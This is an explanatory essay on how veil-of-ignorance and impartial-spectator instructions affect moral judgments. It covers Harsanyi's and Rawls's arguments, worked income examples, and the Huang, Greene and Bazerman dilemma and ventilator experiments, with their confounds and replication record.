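# Veil-of-ignorance and impartial-spectator instructions: how they change moral choices

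## What the two instructions ask and what each predicts

People tend to think that whatever benefits them is fair, which psychologists call self-serving bias. Philosophers have proposed several imaginary standpoints for judging without this bias, and experimenters have turned two of them into instructions for participants. A veil-of-ignorance instruction asks people to choose as if they did not know which of the affected people they will be. An impartial-spectator instruction asks them to judge as an informed outsider who neither gains nor loses from the outcome. In *X-Phi and Impartiality Thought Experiments*, Paulo and Pölzler (2020) group the two together because both aim at impartiality. But the two instructions set quite different tasks and may lead to different answers.

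The footbridge dilemma illustrates the difference. A runaway trolley is about to kill five people on the track. A bystander on a footbridge can save them only by pushing a large stranger onto the track, which will stop the trolley but kill the stranger. This is a sacrificial dilemma, one where harming or abandoning one person saves several others. Pushing is the aggregate-welfare choice, the option with the largest total benefit; many papers call it "utilitarian". Most people decline to push, as Martin, Kusev and colleagues recount in *Moral Decision Making* (2021), even though most would turn a switch that sends the trolley towards one person instead of five.

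An equal-odds veil gives the chooser the same stated chance of being each affected person. In this case six lives are at stake, so the chooser has a 1 in 6 chance of being the stranger and a 5 in 6 chance of being someone on the track. The chooser therefore has a 5 in 6 chance of living if the bystander pushes and a 1 in 6 chance if the bystander does nothing. The chooser has to say which of these gambles they would want for themselves, and they can answer without any moral philosophy.

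A spectator will not be any of the six people, so he has no 5/6 or 1/6 chance to weigh. He knows that saving five people means shoving a man to his death, and he still has to decide whether that is right. The instruction removes anything he could personally gain or lose but leaves him to find his own rule. Martin and colleagues note that Jeremy Bentham, the founder of utilitarianism, wanted lawmakers to act as impartial spectators while they pursued the greatest happiness of the greatest number. A spectator who follows Bentham pushes the man, while an equally impartial spectator who shares Immanuel Kant's view that some acts are wrong whatever they achieve does not.

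The veil should therefore move people towards pushing, while the spectator instruction should have little effect in this case. The bystander on the bridge is not risking his own life, so there is hardly any self-interest to remove. The spectator instruction should have more effect when the person judging stands to gain or lose, for instance when dividing money that includes their own share.

### Smith, Harsanyi and Rawls

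The spectator is the older idea. David Hume wrote in 1739 of a "judicious spectator" to explain how people with clashing interests agree in their moral judgments by setting those interests aside in imagination. Adam Smith, in *The Theory of Moral Sentiments* (1759), made the impartial spectator a standard to judge by. Smith's spectator enters into the feelings of each person concerned and asks whether an onlooker could share them. A man's fury at a small insult fails that test, even if it felt justified to him. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Original Position* counts Smith's spectator among the classic versions of "the moral point of view".

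This procedure does not obviously require adding up people's satisfactions, but the political philosopher John Rawls treated the sympathetic spectator of Hume and Smith as a route to utilitarianism. As the Stanford Encyclopedia explains the reasoning, a spectator who knows everyone's desires and gives them all equal consideration will favour whatever satisfies those desires most in total. On that reading, the spectator would push the stranger. A spectator closer to Smith's description might refuse, sharing the stranger's resentment at being used to stop the trolley.

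The equal-chance chooser comes from the economist John Harsanyi, who sketched the argument in a few lines in a 1953 paper and went through it in more detail in 1955. *Social evaluation under risk and uncertainty* (Mongin and Pivato, 2018) explains that Harsanyi used the theory of rational gambling, which John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern had recently developed, to rank whole societies. Economists now call his argument the Impartial Observer Theorem.

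Harsanyi's observer works under two stipulations, which Heath (1988) lays out. The observer has an equal chance of taking the place of any member of society, and must judge each place by the feelings and attitudes of the person who occupies it. The rest is arithmetic. To find the expected utility of a gamble, one multiplies the value of each outcome by its probability and adds up the products. With *n* people, each place has probability 1/*n*. If *u*ᵢ stands for how well person *i* fares, by that person's own lights, the gamble is worth

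$$EU = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} u_i$$

This is the average utility, which Harsanyi's 1955 paper calls the "arithmetical mean of the utilities of all individuals in the society" (quoted in the essay *Harsanyi's simple “proof” of utilitarianism*). As long as the number of people stays the same, the option with the highest average also has the highest total. So a chooser who cares about nobody else ranks options exactly as a utilitarian would.

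Following the stipulation about other people's feelings takes considerable imagination. Weithman (2025), in *Avoiding risks behind the veil of ignorance*, quotes a late formulation in which the chooser expects to end up in another person's position with that person's utility function. Someone who loves solitude, for example, has to value a crowded city flat as its sociable tenant does. Participants in experiments rarely have to imagine tastes so different from their own, because nearly everybody wants the outcomes they consider, such as surviving or receiving money.

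Rawls made the veil famous in *A Theory of Justice* (1971), where he used it for a different purpose. In what he called the original position, imaginary parties agree on principles for the basic institutions of their society, including the constitution, the economy and the legal form of the family. They do not know their class, race, sex, talents or religion. Rawls compared them to trustees, each doing the best they can for the person they represent, so they are not selfish in the ordinary sense. He argued that such parties would insist on equal basic liberties for all and fair equality of opportunity, and would then allow economic inequalities only where these most benefit the worst-off.

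The argument uses maximin, the rule of choosing the option whose worst-off person fares best. In symbols, the chooser looks for the option *x* that achieves

$$\max_x \; \min_i \; u_i(x)$$

Rawls would have measured each position by its share of what he called primary goods (rights, opportunities, income, the social bases of self-respect) rather than by utility. With either measure, only the lowest position counts, however many people are in it.

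### What the veil hides

Harsanyi and Rawls both start from people who do not know who they are, but they reach opposite recommendations, partly because their veils hide different amounts of other information. Paulo and Pölzler describe a thin veil as hiding facts about the chooser, such as age, race, wealth, health and convictions. A thick veil also hides basic facts about the society, such as its wealth, resources and population. Harsanyi's veil is thin. His observer can know everything about everyone, including what they want, except which of them he is.

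Suppose that many members of a segregated society hold racist preferences. An observer behind a thin veil has to count those preferences along with all the others, which adds support for laws that satisfy them. Rawls wanted the thicker veil because he wanted principles that people could use to judge such preferences and the institutions that bred them. Weithman adds that Rawls wanted more from the veil than impartiality. He also wanted principles that hold for people simply as moral persons, which would rule out principles chosen in light of one society's history and economy.

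The veils in experiments are thin. Paulo and Pölzler point out that participants in most studies of distributive principles lacked only the knowledge of their own income. People in later versions also generally say what they themselves would endorse, whereas Rawls invited readers to work out what idealised representatives would agree on. An experiment with a thin veil can therefore show what people choose when they do not know their own place, but it is at best indirect evidence about the original position.

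Whether people know the odds is separate from how thick the veil is, since an experimenter can hide someone's identity with or without stating the chances. Rawls's parties don't know the odds. Davies, in *John Rawls and the “Veil of Ignorance”*, explains why: people who knew that their society was 90% Catholic could reserve the best rewards for Catholics and expect to benefit. Harsanyi answered that a chooser with no reason to think one position more likely than another should treat them all as equally likely, a rule known as the principle of insufficient reason. The averaging formula then applies again. Rawls rejected this step because there seem to be "no objective grounds" for assuming an equal chance of turning out to be anybody, as he wrote in a passage reproduced in a Pomona College handout.

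Harsanyi also thought maximin was a bad rule for anyone to follow, and Rawls supplied one of the best examples against it. In the example, a person chooses between a lottery that pays either 0 or *n* and one that pays either 1/*n* or 1. Maximin selects the second lottery for every positive *n*, because its worst outcome, 1/*n*, is better than 0. At *n* = 100, the person gives up a chance of 100 units to guarantee at least a hundredth of a unit, which is absurd unless they need that hundredth to survive.

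Rawls accepted that maximin is usually a poor guide and defended it for special circumstances. The Stanford Encyclopedia lists three conditions: the chooser has no reliable basis for estimating probabilities; the cautious option guarantees a result they can live with, so they care relatively little about getting more; and the other options include results they could not accept. Rawls later wrote that the first condition plays only a minor part in the argument, which rests mainly on the other two. So although most of the experiments state the odds, this alone does not make it unreasonable to protect the worst position.

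Rawls has another argument that does not depend on attitudes to risk. The parties make their agreement in good faith and will have to live by it willingly once the veil lifts. Rawls doubted that people at the bottom of a society could sincerely endorse a principle that kept them there so that better-placed people could have more. He called this problem "the strains of commitment". Participants answering a questionnaire do not face it, because they do not have to live by their answers.

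### An example with incomes

Two hypothetical societies have three people each. Society A pays its members 100, 100 and 10. Society B pays everyone 50. Someone who must join one, with an equal chance of being each member, faces an average income of 70 in A and 50 in B. The lowest income is 10 in A and 50 in B.

A risk-neutral chooser, who values every unit of money the same, takes A. Most people do not value money that way, since an extra 10 means more to someone who has 10 than to someone who has 100. Economists often represent this with the logarithm of income. The average logarithm is 3.84 in A and 3.91 in B, so a chooser with logarithmic utility takes B, as does a follower of maximin. Harsanyi's formula is compatible with both choices because it averages utilities without specifying how much utility money brings.

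The philosopher Lara Buchak has defended a rule between averaging and maximin, which gives more weight to the worse-off without ignoring everybody else. As Weithman explains it, one starts from the worst outcome and adds each possible improvement, multiplied by a discounted probability of getting at least that much. One of Buchak's examples of a cautious discount is to square the probability. In society A, the chooser is sure of 10 and has a 2 in 3 chance of 90 more. Squaring 2/3 gives 4/9, and four ninths of 90 is 40, so A is worth 50 to this chooser, the same as B. The chooser is therefore indifferent between the two, and would choose B if the discount were slightly more cautious.

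Now add a society C that pays 90, 60 and 45.

| Society | Incomes | Average | Average of logarithms | Lowest | Value with squared probabilities |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 100, 100, 10 | 70 | 3.84 | 10 | 50 |
| B | 50, 50, 50 | 50 | 3.91 | 50 | 50 |
| C | 90, 60, 45 | 65 | 4.13 | 45 | 55 |

With C available, the risk-neutral chooser stays with A and the follower of maximin stays with B. The chooser with logarithmic utility moves from B to C, and Buchak's cautious chooser also moves to C. C also wins under a floor constraint of 40, which maximises the average while guaranteeing everyone at least 40. A rule of this kind was the most common choice in the best-known veil experiments on dividing money. When only A and B are on offer, all of these choosers except the risk-neutral one and the indifferent one appear to favour the worst-off, so a third option is needed to distinguish them.

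Society C also weakens Rawls's case for caution. If an income of 10 means destitution and 50 a decent life, then A contains a result that nobody could accept and B does not, so the conditions for maximin hold. But C's lowest income of 45 may be quite decent too. Choosing B over C then gives up 15 in average income to raise the lowest income by 5, without preventing a disaster. The Stanford Encyclopedia makes a similar point about the original position: maximin is no longer the rational strategy once the rival principles guarantee basic liberties, equal opportunities and a social minimum.

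An experimenter who sees only that someone chose B also cannot tell why. The person may be afraid of landing on 10, or they may think that a just society puts its poorest member first. Rawls (1974), in *Some Reasons for the Maximin Criterion*, insisted that maximin as a standard of equity and maximin as a rule for choice under uncertainty are "two very different things", and set out to defend the standard without relying on the rule.

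### When the only outcomes are living and dying

Almost none of this disagreement applies to the footbridge case. If *a* is the value of living and *b* is the value of dying, then behind the equal-odds veil pushing is worth (5/6)*a* + (1/6)*b*, and doing nothing is worth (1/6)*a* + (5/6)*b*. The difference is (2/3)(*a* − *b*), so pushing is better for anyone who would rather live than die.

Attitude to risk does not affect the comparison. With incomes, it mattered how much better 100 is than 50, compared with how much better 50 is than 10. With only two outcomes, there is no middle value to place, so a logarithm or any other curve cannot change the ranking. Discounting the probabilities does not change it either, as long as a better chance is still worth more than a worse one. Squaring the chances of living, for example, gives 25/36 and 1/36, and pushing still ranks higher. Even an enthusiastic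 gambler has no reason to prefer the 1 in 6 chance, because gamblers accept bad odds for a bigger prize, and here the prize is the same.

Martin and colleagues discuss a case in which a self-driving car can swerve, which gives the chooser a 9 in 10 chance of living, or stay on its path, which gives a 1 in 10 chance. They call swerving "risk-averse" and staying "risk-seeking", and they suspect that participants in the dilemma experiments chose the option that saves more lives out of caution. But caution isn't needed to explain the choice, because people who enjoy risk should also prefer the better chance of living. Martin and colleagues' criticism about self-interest is stronger, because wanting to survive is enough to explain the choice behind the veil. That choice alone is therefore no evidence that the person cares about how many lives are saved.

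Maximin doesn't favor either option. Somebody dies whether or not the bystander pushes, so the worst-off person fares equally badly both ways. The case also doesn't meet the conditions Rawls described for using maximin, since neither option guarantees the chooser an acceptable outcome.

Self-interest favours saving the larger group only if the chooser has an equal chance of being each person, rather than an equal chance of being in each role. The footbridge case has six people in danger but only two roles, on the track and on the bridge. If an experimenter gives the chooser an even chance of each role, the chooser has a 1 in 2 chance of living whether they choose to push or do nothing. Self-interest then favours neither choice, although the number of deaths under each is unchanged. Martin and colleagues favour a veil of this sort for self-driving cars, with even odds of being a passenger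 or a pedestrian, because it removes the selfish reason for saving the larger group.

Paulo and Pölzler raise a different worry about the odds. The psychologists who ran the 2019 dilemma experiments told participants their chances, but people who did not know them might fear that the odds were much worse than 5 in 6. Paulo and Pölzler also suggest a version nearer to Rawls's concern with whole societies. In a population of 1,000, a policy of pushing gives each person a 5 in 1,000 chance of being saved by it and a 1 in 1,000 chance of being killed by it. Pushing is still five times as likely to save a person as to kill them, but it now raises their chance of survival by only 4 in 1,000, down from 4 in 6. A person might reasonably give up that gain to avoid living in a society where strangers are allowed to push them off bridges. The simple argument considers only whether people live or die,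 so it does not settle the matter once this reason counts. Nor does it settle cases where the people at risk differ in age, or where some of them would be injured and not killed.

So the list of options determines much of the answer before anyone goes behind a veil. In a dilemma with two possible actions, where each person either lives or dies, a self-interested chooser has reason only to pick the action that saves more people. A choice among income distributions leaves room for averaging, maximin and everything between them, but the experimenter decides which options to offer, and so which of these principles would lead to different choices. Rawls's parties also choose from a list, in their case one of established conceptions of justice. In the experiments reported in *Using the Veil of Ignorance to align AI systems with principles of justice*, participants chose between a prioritarian principle,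 under which an AI assistant helps the worst-off first, and a principle of maximising the total. Participants who wanted a floor constraint could not express that by picking either one.

The same difficulty arises with moral labels, the recorded verdicts on cases or on an AI system's answers that developers use to train or test a model. If labelers judge life-and-death cases from behind an equal-odds veil, their verdicts may reflect which option gave them the better chance of surviving, while spectators' verdicts on the same cases would reflect what they think is right. A model could learn different lessons from the two sets of labels.

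## Veil reasoning before moral dilemmas: the 2019 experiments

A choice from behind an equal-odds veil may show only that the chooser wants to live, so an experimenter who wants to know whether making the choice affects people's moral views has to ask for those views separately. Huang, Greene and Bazerman did so in *Veil-Of-Ignorance Reasoning Favors the Greater Good* (2019), which reports seven experiments with 6,261 participants. They preregistered four of the experiments, recording their plans before collecting the data.

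The experiments used four dilemmas: the footbridge case, a hospital short of oxygen, the programming of self-driving cars, and a real donation to one of two charities. In all four, people who had just answered a question from behind the veil chose the option with greater total welfare more often than people who had not.

### A selfish question, then a moral one

The researchers used a two-stage design. In the footbridge experiments, they randomly assigned participants to a veil group or a control group. The veil group first imagined having an equal chance of being any of the six people whose lives were at stake, and said what they would want the decision-maker to do "from a purely self-interested perspective". They then read the standard footbridge dilemma, which mentions no odds, and judged whether pushing was morally acceptable. The control group read and judged only the standard dilemma.

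The researchers count only the answers to the standard dilemma as the result, which partly addresses the concern about self-interest. In the first stage, the odds openly appeal to selfishness, as Martin and colleagues complain. By the second stage, the participant is no longer one of the six and gains nothing from the push. If more people in the veil group approve of pushing, their moral judgments differ from the control group's, or at least the judgments they are willing to report do.

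A participant can want the bystander to push, for the better odds, and still judge the push to be wrong. Similarly, a patient on a waiting list may want the surgeon to let him jump the queue and still think the surgeon would be wrong to agree. If all participants separated what they want from what they think is right, the two groups would give the same moral judgments.

The veil group has more to understand than the control group, which is a practical weakness of the design. When the team later used the same procedure for a dilemma about ventilators, it expected from its earlier work to exclude about a third of its recruits, mostly for failing comprehension questions. The veil group lost more people than the control group, and those who remained in it had passed a harder test. If careful readers are also more likely to favour the larger number, the veil group could favour it more often even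 if the veil changed nobody's mind. The ventilator result held when the researchers included the excluded people, so the difference in exclusions probably isn't the main explanation of the 2019 results either.

### The four dilemmas

Relatively few people favour pushing in the footbridge case, which leaves plenty of room for that number to rise. The team seems to have started with this case. Its conference poster, *Veil of Ignorance Increases Utilitarian Moral Judgment* (Huang, Greene and Bazerman, 2017), reported an increase in judgments favouring aggregate welfare in two footbridge studies and in a third study with a medical case and a self-driving car. The poster described this as "contrary to the Rawlsian account". That is too strong, because maximin favours neither option in the footbridge case and Rawls meant his veil for whole societies. The 2019 paper is more careful and presents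 the dilemmas as a new and narrower use of the veil.

*How to trick your mind into making fair decisions* (Suttie, 2019) describes a hospital case that involves no physical shove. The hospital has limited oxygen, and taking one patient off it would save nine earthquake victims. Participants in the veil group imagined a 1 in 10 chance of being the patient and a 9 in 10 chance of being one of the victims. All participants then said whether they would take the patient off oxygen if they were in charge, and how moral or immoral that would be. The veil group chose to take the patient off oxygen significantly more often and also rated the decision as more moral. The difference on both questions matters because a person can admit that they would do something while still thinking it wrong.

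In the self-driving car case, a car is heading for nine pedestrians. It can continue and kill them, or swerve into a wall and kill its passenger. Participants judged whether it is acceptable to program cars to minimise the total loss of life, which is a rule for many cars rather than a single act. This gives them a stake that they do not have in the footbridge case, because most people walk along roads and ride in cars, and might one day be the pedestrian or the passenger.

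In the charity experiment, American participants chose whether to give $200 to a charity in India, where it would cure two people of blindness, or to one in the United States, where it would cure one person. The researchers said they would draw one participant at random and send a real $200 to the charity that person had chosen. According to Marketplace's *Want to be fair? Try ignorance* (2020), the veil group first considered a 1 in 3 chance of being the American who benefited and a 2 in 3 chance of being one of the Indians. Huang said in the accompanying interview that this group was more likely to give the $200 to the Indian charity.

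In this experiment, helping the larger group competes with loyalty to one's own country but does not require harming anyone. Greene told Suttie that the exercise "gives greater weight to concerns for impartiality". The result also shows that the effect extends beyond opinions about imaginary cases. But participants were directing somebody else's $200, and each choice had only a small chance of taking effect. The experiment does not test whether the veil makes people more willing to give up their own money.

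| Dilemma | Aggregate-welfare choice | Chooser's chance of benefiting from it | Chance under the alternative | Question in the second stage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Footbridge | Push one man to save five people | 5 in 6 | 1 in 6 | Is pushing morally acceptable? |
| Hospital oxygen | Take one patient off oxygen to save nine | 9 in 10 | 1 in 10 | Would you do it, and how moral would it be? |
| Self-driving car | Kill one passenger to save nine pedestrians | 9 in 10 | 1 in 10 | Is it acceptable to program cars this way? |
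| Charity | Cure two people in India and not one in the US | 2 in 3 | 1 in 3 | Which charity should receive the money? |

The reasons for resisting the aggregate-welfare choice differ in each row. People may object to using a man as an obstacle, withdrawing treatment from a patient who already has it, letting a car sacrifice its own passenger, or passing over a compatriot. Veil reasoning changed the results in all four cases, so it must affect more than one of these objections.

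In every row, favoring the larger group gives the chooser better odds, so none shows what people would choose behind an impartial veil that gave them no selfish reason to favor the larger number.

The veil can lead people to choose an option "more often" while leaving most people's answers unchanged, and samples of a few hundred can reveal such a shift. With 735 participants split evenly between two groups, as in one of the self-driving car experiments, researchers have about an 80% chance of detecting a true difference of ten percentage points. In the larger of the two ventilator studies, the veil raised approval from 53% to 61%, so it changed the answers of about eight people in every hundred. Greene told Suttie that people's choices in the 2019 experiments did not differ by race, gender or other characteristics, though age mattered a good deal in the ventilator dilemma.

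### Is it the equal chances or the arithmetic?

The veil group differs in more than impartial reasoning from a control group that skips the first stage. Its members have also read an extra version of the case, worked with probabilities, imagined themselves in other people's places, and already committed themselves to an answer. Any of these could affect the moral judgment that follows, and the team designed four of its seven experiments to separate them from impartiality.

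The clearest of these experiments is Study 5, which was preregistered and had 735 participants. In the veil condition, people considering a self-driving car dilemma imagined a 1 in 10 chance of being the passenger and a 9 in 10 chance of being one of the nine pedestrians. In the control condition, the researchers reversed these odds. Both groups then judged whether it was acceptable to program cars to minimise deaths.

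The reversed odds are far from impartial. A 1 in 10 chance spread over nine pedestrians gives each of them a 1 in 90 chance, so the participant is 81 times as likely to be the passenger as to be any particular pedestrian. The task is otherwise almost the same. Both groups read about the same crash twice, worked with the same two fractions and imagined being both the passenger and a pedestrian. The veil group gave more aggregate-welfare answers than the reversed-odds group. If doing sums had made people more calculating, or if imagining the pedestrians' fear had made people want to save them, approval should have risen equally in both groups.

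This is good evidence that arithmetic and general perspective taking cannot explain the whole effect, though the researchers grant that both factors may still contribute. The control also addresses the explanation that a grim scenario provokes less emotion the second time, because people in the reversed-odds group had also seen the scenario before.

The two conditions also differed in which answer was selfish, although the researchers described impartial thinking as the only difference. With the veil's odds, swerving gives the participant a 9 in 10 chance of living. With the reversed odds, swerving gives only a 1 in 10 chance, so a self-interested person wants the car to stay on course. The two groups therefore tended to give opposite answers about the same car just before the moral question. If participants stick to their earlier answers, the veil group will approve of swerving more often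 than the reversed-odds group, even if nobody in either group has thought about impartiality.

Anchoring is the influence of an earlier number or answer on a later one, whether or not the earlier one is relevant. Huang and colleagues conclude from all their experiments that anchoring does not explain their results. They seem to have strengthened this part of their case late on. The version they posted in July 2019 had six experiments, 5,785 participants and three preregistrations, and its abstract ruled out only "a simple anchoring account". The version published that November added one experiment, one preregistration and 476 participants, and its abstract ruled out "anchoring" without the qualification. The added experiment was probably an anchoring control.

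Even with a good anchoring control, participants may match their second answer to their first because they want to be consistent. Anchoring in the narrow sense can occur when the two questions are unrelated, so an experimenter can test for it with a first question that draws a similar answer without giving the participant an equal chance of being each person affected. The wish to be consistent depends on participants seeing that both questions concern the same car, or the same man on the bridge, and feeling that their answers should match.

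### How a selfish answer could change a moral one

The researchers attribute the shift to impartial thinking, which could work by showing participants a reason they had missed. In the footbridge case, someone might reason: "If I could have been any of the six, I would have wanted the push. Each of the six would have wanted it too, if asked before they knew their places. I am now only an onlooker, but that doesn't change what they stand to lose. So there is a reason to push that I overlooked when all I could think about was the shove."

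Participants have to work out for themselves why a selfish choice between gambles should bear on right and wrong. Greene told Suttie that the exercise "doesn't require any warm fellow feeling for humanity". The argument does not prove that the push is right. A participant may accept that all six people would have wanted it beforehand and still think that the wrong done to the stranger is worse. That would explain why some people change their answer and others do not.

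A less flattering explanation is that participants want to appear consistent. Someone who has just said "push" may find it awkward to call pushing unacceptable, and may approve of it for that reason. People do seem to adjust their moral verdicts when they see related cases side by side. In *If You're Going to Do Wrong, at Least Do It Right*, Barak-Corren, Tsay and colleagues (2016) gave people the footbridge case together with the version in which the trolley can be diverted. These cases usually draw opposite verdicts, but considering both at once made people's judgments more consistent.

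People who want to be consistent could give up either of two conflicting verdicts. Someone who sees both trolley cases together could start approving of the push or stop approving of the diversion. In the two-stage design, however, participants give their selfish answer before they reach the moral question, so only the moral answer can still change. Since most selfish answers favour the larger group, any wish to be consistent will shift moral answers towards that group too.

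Some evidence suggests that the pull toward consistency is limited. In the larger ventilator study, 77% of the veil group wanted the aggregate-welfare choice for themselves, but only 61% then judged it morally acceptable. At least 16% of the group therefore wanted that choice but did not judge it morally acceptable. So people do not automatically repeat their first answer, although some of those who changed their moral view may still have done so to be consistent.

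Participants may also guess what the researchers hope to find. Those who answer two questions about the same bridge in a row may infer that the first is supposed to affect the second, and some may answer accordingly. Random assignment doesn't prevent this, because only the veil group gets this cue. Reversing the odds doesn't prevent it either, because a participant who thinks the researchers want matching answers will approve of swerving after the veil's odds and disapprove after the reversed ones. The charity experiment makes this explanation somewhat less likely, because a participant who wanted the money to help an American would have had to risk giving that up to please the researchers, although the risk was small.

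Hypothetical figures help show what the reversed-odds control can and cannot distinguish. Suppose 50% of people approve of swerving when they have answered no earlier question, and 60% approve after veil-of-ignorance reasoning.

| If the veil works because... | No earlier question | After the veil | After reversed odds |
|---|---|---|---|
| arithmetic or perspective taking raises approval | 50% | 60% | 60% |
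| equal chances reveal a reason | 50% | 60% | 50% |
| people stick to their earlier answer | 50% | 60% | 40% |
| people guess that matching answers are wanted | 50% | 60% | 40% |

Study 5 found more approval after the veil than after the reversed odds, which counts against the explanation in the top row and fits all the others. Comparing the reversed-odds group with people who had answered no earlier question would help distinguish the remaining explanations. If equal chances reveal a moral reason, people who have considered unfair odds should see that their selfish answer has no moral weight and disregard it, so their judgments should resemble those of people who skipped the exercise. If people stick to their earlier answer or try to give matching ones, approval should be lower after the reversed odds than among people who skipped the exercise.

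That comparison would still not separate the wish to be consistent from the wish to be helpful. An experimenter could separate them by telling some participants that the researchers expect the two answers to match and others that the researchers expect them to differ. If the shift were nearly the same in both groups, helpfulness could explain little of it.

Recognising a reason and wanting to be consistent can also overlap. A person may want their answers to match because they have decided that the two questions are alike in every way that matters, which is itself a moral thought. Anyone who hopes to use the veil to improve judgment needs to know whether participants would stand by the connection between the questions on reflection. Researchers would learn more about that from interviews, or from a follow-up some weeks later, than from another comparison of percentages.

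Economists have studied a related effect in experiments where people make decisions before learning their role in a game. *Doing the right thing (or not) in a lemons-like situation* (2024) notes that some studies find this changes behaviour, while others find mixed results or no effect. Where there is an effect, people on average act more generously before they know their role. Earlier researchers mostly attributed this to features of the task, such as the number of decisions, the complexity of the information and how likely the task is to stir up emotions. The 2024 paper instead proposes that mentioning the uncertainty "awakens or reinforces a Kantian moral concern", roughly a readiness to ask what would happen if everyone acted the same way.

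This explanation is close to the idea that participants recognise a reason, since in both cases uncertainty about one's place draws attention to a moral consideration. But the players in those games are still uncertain when they decide, and their own payoff depends on the decision. By the second stage of the 2019 experiments, participants are no longer imagining that uncertainty, so a Kantian concern could explain the shift only if it lasted beyond the exercise that prompted it.

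### The replication record

A limited search found no independent team that had repeated any of the 2019 experiments with the same materials and procedure. The effect has recurred across four dilemmas and in the two ventilator studies, but Huang, Greene and Bazerman took part in all of that work. Repetition by the same researchers guards against chance findings, but is less useful against quirks in how they write scenarios or choose which participants to exclude.

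*Moral reasoning behind the veil of ignorance* (Bruno, 2023) reports two studies by researchers in Padua on veil reasoning about self-driving cars. The researchers wanted to extend the idea, so the studies test whether the veil matters in new conditions more than whether the original result replicates.

Independent replications are particularly desirable here because Greene also co-authored an earlier finding, which has not held up, that a short task before moral dilemmas raised the rate of aggregate-welfare choices. Paxton, Ungar and Greene (2012), in *Reflection and reasoning in moral judgment*, had participants complete the Cognitive Reflection Test, a set of puzzles in which the answer that first comes to mind is wrong. People who did the puzzles before the dilemmas made more aggregate-welfare judgments. The proposed explanation was that the puzzles made people more reflective, and that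 reflection overrode their emotional aversion to killing one person to save many.

FORRT's entry on *Reflection and Reasoning in Moral Judgment*, in an online atlas of replications, lists two failed attempts to repeat the study. One was part of a large project on experimental philosophy that Cova and colleagues published in 2018. In the other, reported in a 2023 review of student replications by Boyce and colleagues, participants did not give more aggregate-welfare answers after the puzzles.

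A student report, *Replication of Experiment 1 by Paxton, Unger, and Greene*, gives figures for Fereday's 2019 attempt. People who did the puzzles first rated the acceptability of the aggregate-welfare option at 3.54 on average, against 3.66 for people who did the dilemmas first. The difference is tiny and in the opposite direction to the one predicted. With only 84 participants, the study would probably have missed anything but a fairly large effect, so it is weak evidence on its own. Fereday had also rewritten the puzzles and added a fourth. But the other attempts also failed to replicate the effect, and researchers have had similar trouble replicating related findings, such as the claim that time pressure makes people less likely to choose the aggregate-welfare option.

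This failure does not carry over to the veil experiments. The puzzles are unrelated to trolley dilemmas, so they could change moral judgments only by altering how people think in general. The veiled question concerns the same dilemma the participant is about to judge and introduces a consideration relevant to that judgment. The later experiments were also large and partly preregistered.

If the veil moves people towards choosing the greater total welfare, it is unlikely to do so just by getting them to think harder. That explanation would fit Greene's theory that aggregate-welfare judgments come from reflective reasoning, while judgments that follow moral rules come from automatic emotional responses. On that theory, almost anything that makes people stop and think should favour the larger total. The failed replications undermine this explanation. *Reflective reasoning enhances norm sensitivity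 in moral dilemmas* (Kara-Yakoubian, 2025) also reports research that counts against it. When people thought about the reasons for their choices, they became more sensitive to moral norms but no more sensitive to consequences.

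## Who changes their mind: older and younger people judging who gets a ventilator

In the footbridge experiments, the veil raised approval of pushing even though there was hardly any self-interest to remove. In real disputes, such as those over a pension or a hospital bed, people often stand to gain or lose from the answer, personally or as members of a group. A veil might remove the influence of that self-interest, or it might move everyone's judgments in the same direction, whatever they stand to gain or lose.

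The two effects look different in the data. Suppose 70% of the people who would gain from a policy approve of it, and 30% of those who would lose. If a veil only cancels stakes, the two figures should converge, perhaps at 50%, and the average need not change. If it raises approval by ten percentage points in both groups, the figures become 80% and 40%, and the gap stays the same. An experimenter who looked only at the average would miss the first effect.

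### How a stake affects judgments of fairness

Psychologists have found self-serving bias even when little is at stake. Babcock, Loewenstein and Issacharoff (1997), in *Creating Convergence*, describe a 1979 experiment on what a person should be paid for ten hours of work if another person was paid $25 for seven. Participants who imagined that they had worked the ten hours themselves thought $35.24 was fair, while those who imagined that the other person had done so thought $30.29 was fair.

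Babcock and her co-authors studied the same bias in a mock lawsuit over a road accident. Plaintiffs and defendants read identical case materials and guessed what a real judge had awarded. On average, the plaintiffs' guesses were almost twice as high as the defendants'. Babcock and Loewenstein (1997), in *Explaining Bargaining Impasse*, attribute the bias to selective evaluation of information. One version of the lawsuit tested this explanation with something close to a real veil. As Autor (2006) describes it in *Bargaining, Perception, Advocacy and Bias*, half the participants learned their side before reading the materials, and half only after reading them and judging what would be fair. Babcock and colleagues concluded from this work that the bias was a cause of failed negotiations.

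The bias can also be reduced without a veil. When Babcock and colleagues asked each side to list the weaknesses in its own case, the average gap between the two sides' predictions fell from $21,783 to $4,676, and the share of pairs that failed to settle fell from 35% to 4%. Telling people about the bias did nothing, because they expected it in their opponents and thought themselves immune.

The clearest example of removing a personal stake comes from climate policy. In *Behind the veil of ignorance*, Kriss, Loewenstein and colleagues (2011) asked American and Chinese students how two countries should share a cost. Some students read about the United States and China cutting emissions. Others saw the same economic figures for "Country A" and "Country B", which had to pay for a dam.

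| Who gave the answer | Fair share for China | Fair share for Country B |
|---|---|---|
| American students | 41.7% | 33.9% |
| Chinese students | 26.3% | 33.6% |

The Americans' figure fell by about eight points, the Chinese figure rose by about seven, and the midpoint between the two groups stayed at 34%. This pattern would be expected if the disguise removed each group's stake in the answer, and there is no sign that it pushed both groups in the same direction. The disguise also changed the problem from emissions to floods, so it may have removed other considerations along with nationality. It was not an equal-odds veil, because nobody had to imagine a chance of being a citizen of either country.

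### One ventilator and two patients

In *Veil-of-ignorance reasoning mitigates self-serving bias*, Huang, Bernhard and colleagues (2021) applied the two-stage design of the 2019 experiments to a case where participants' own age could give them a stake. They recruited Americans online during a peak of the pandemic, when hospitals feared running out of ventilators.

Participants read about a hospital with one ventilator left. A 65-year-old arrives first, and the staff are preparing to use the ventilator on that patient when a 25-year-old arrives moments later. It would work equally well for either, and whichever patient gets it will live to 80. Participants also read that some ethicists prefer "first come, first served" because it ignores age, and that a utilitarian principle favours saving the most years of life. They then judged whether it was morally acceptable for the doctor to give the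 ventilator to the younger patient.

The veil group first imagined having a 50% chance of being each patient. The researchers explained that if the older patient got the ventilator, the participant would have an even chance of living from 65 to 80 or dying at 25. If the younger patient got it, the participant would have an even chance of living from 25 to 80 or dying at 65. Considering only their own interests, participants said what they would want the doctor to do, and then answered the moral question.

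| Share who found it acceptable to save the younger patient | Control group | Veil group |
|---|---|---|
| Study 1, 414 people | 53.2% | 65.8% |
| Study 2, 1,256 people | 53.0% | 61.2% |

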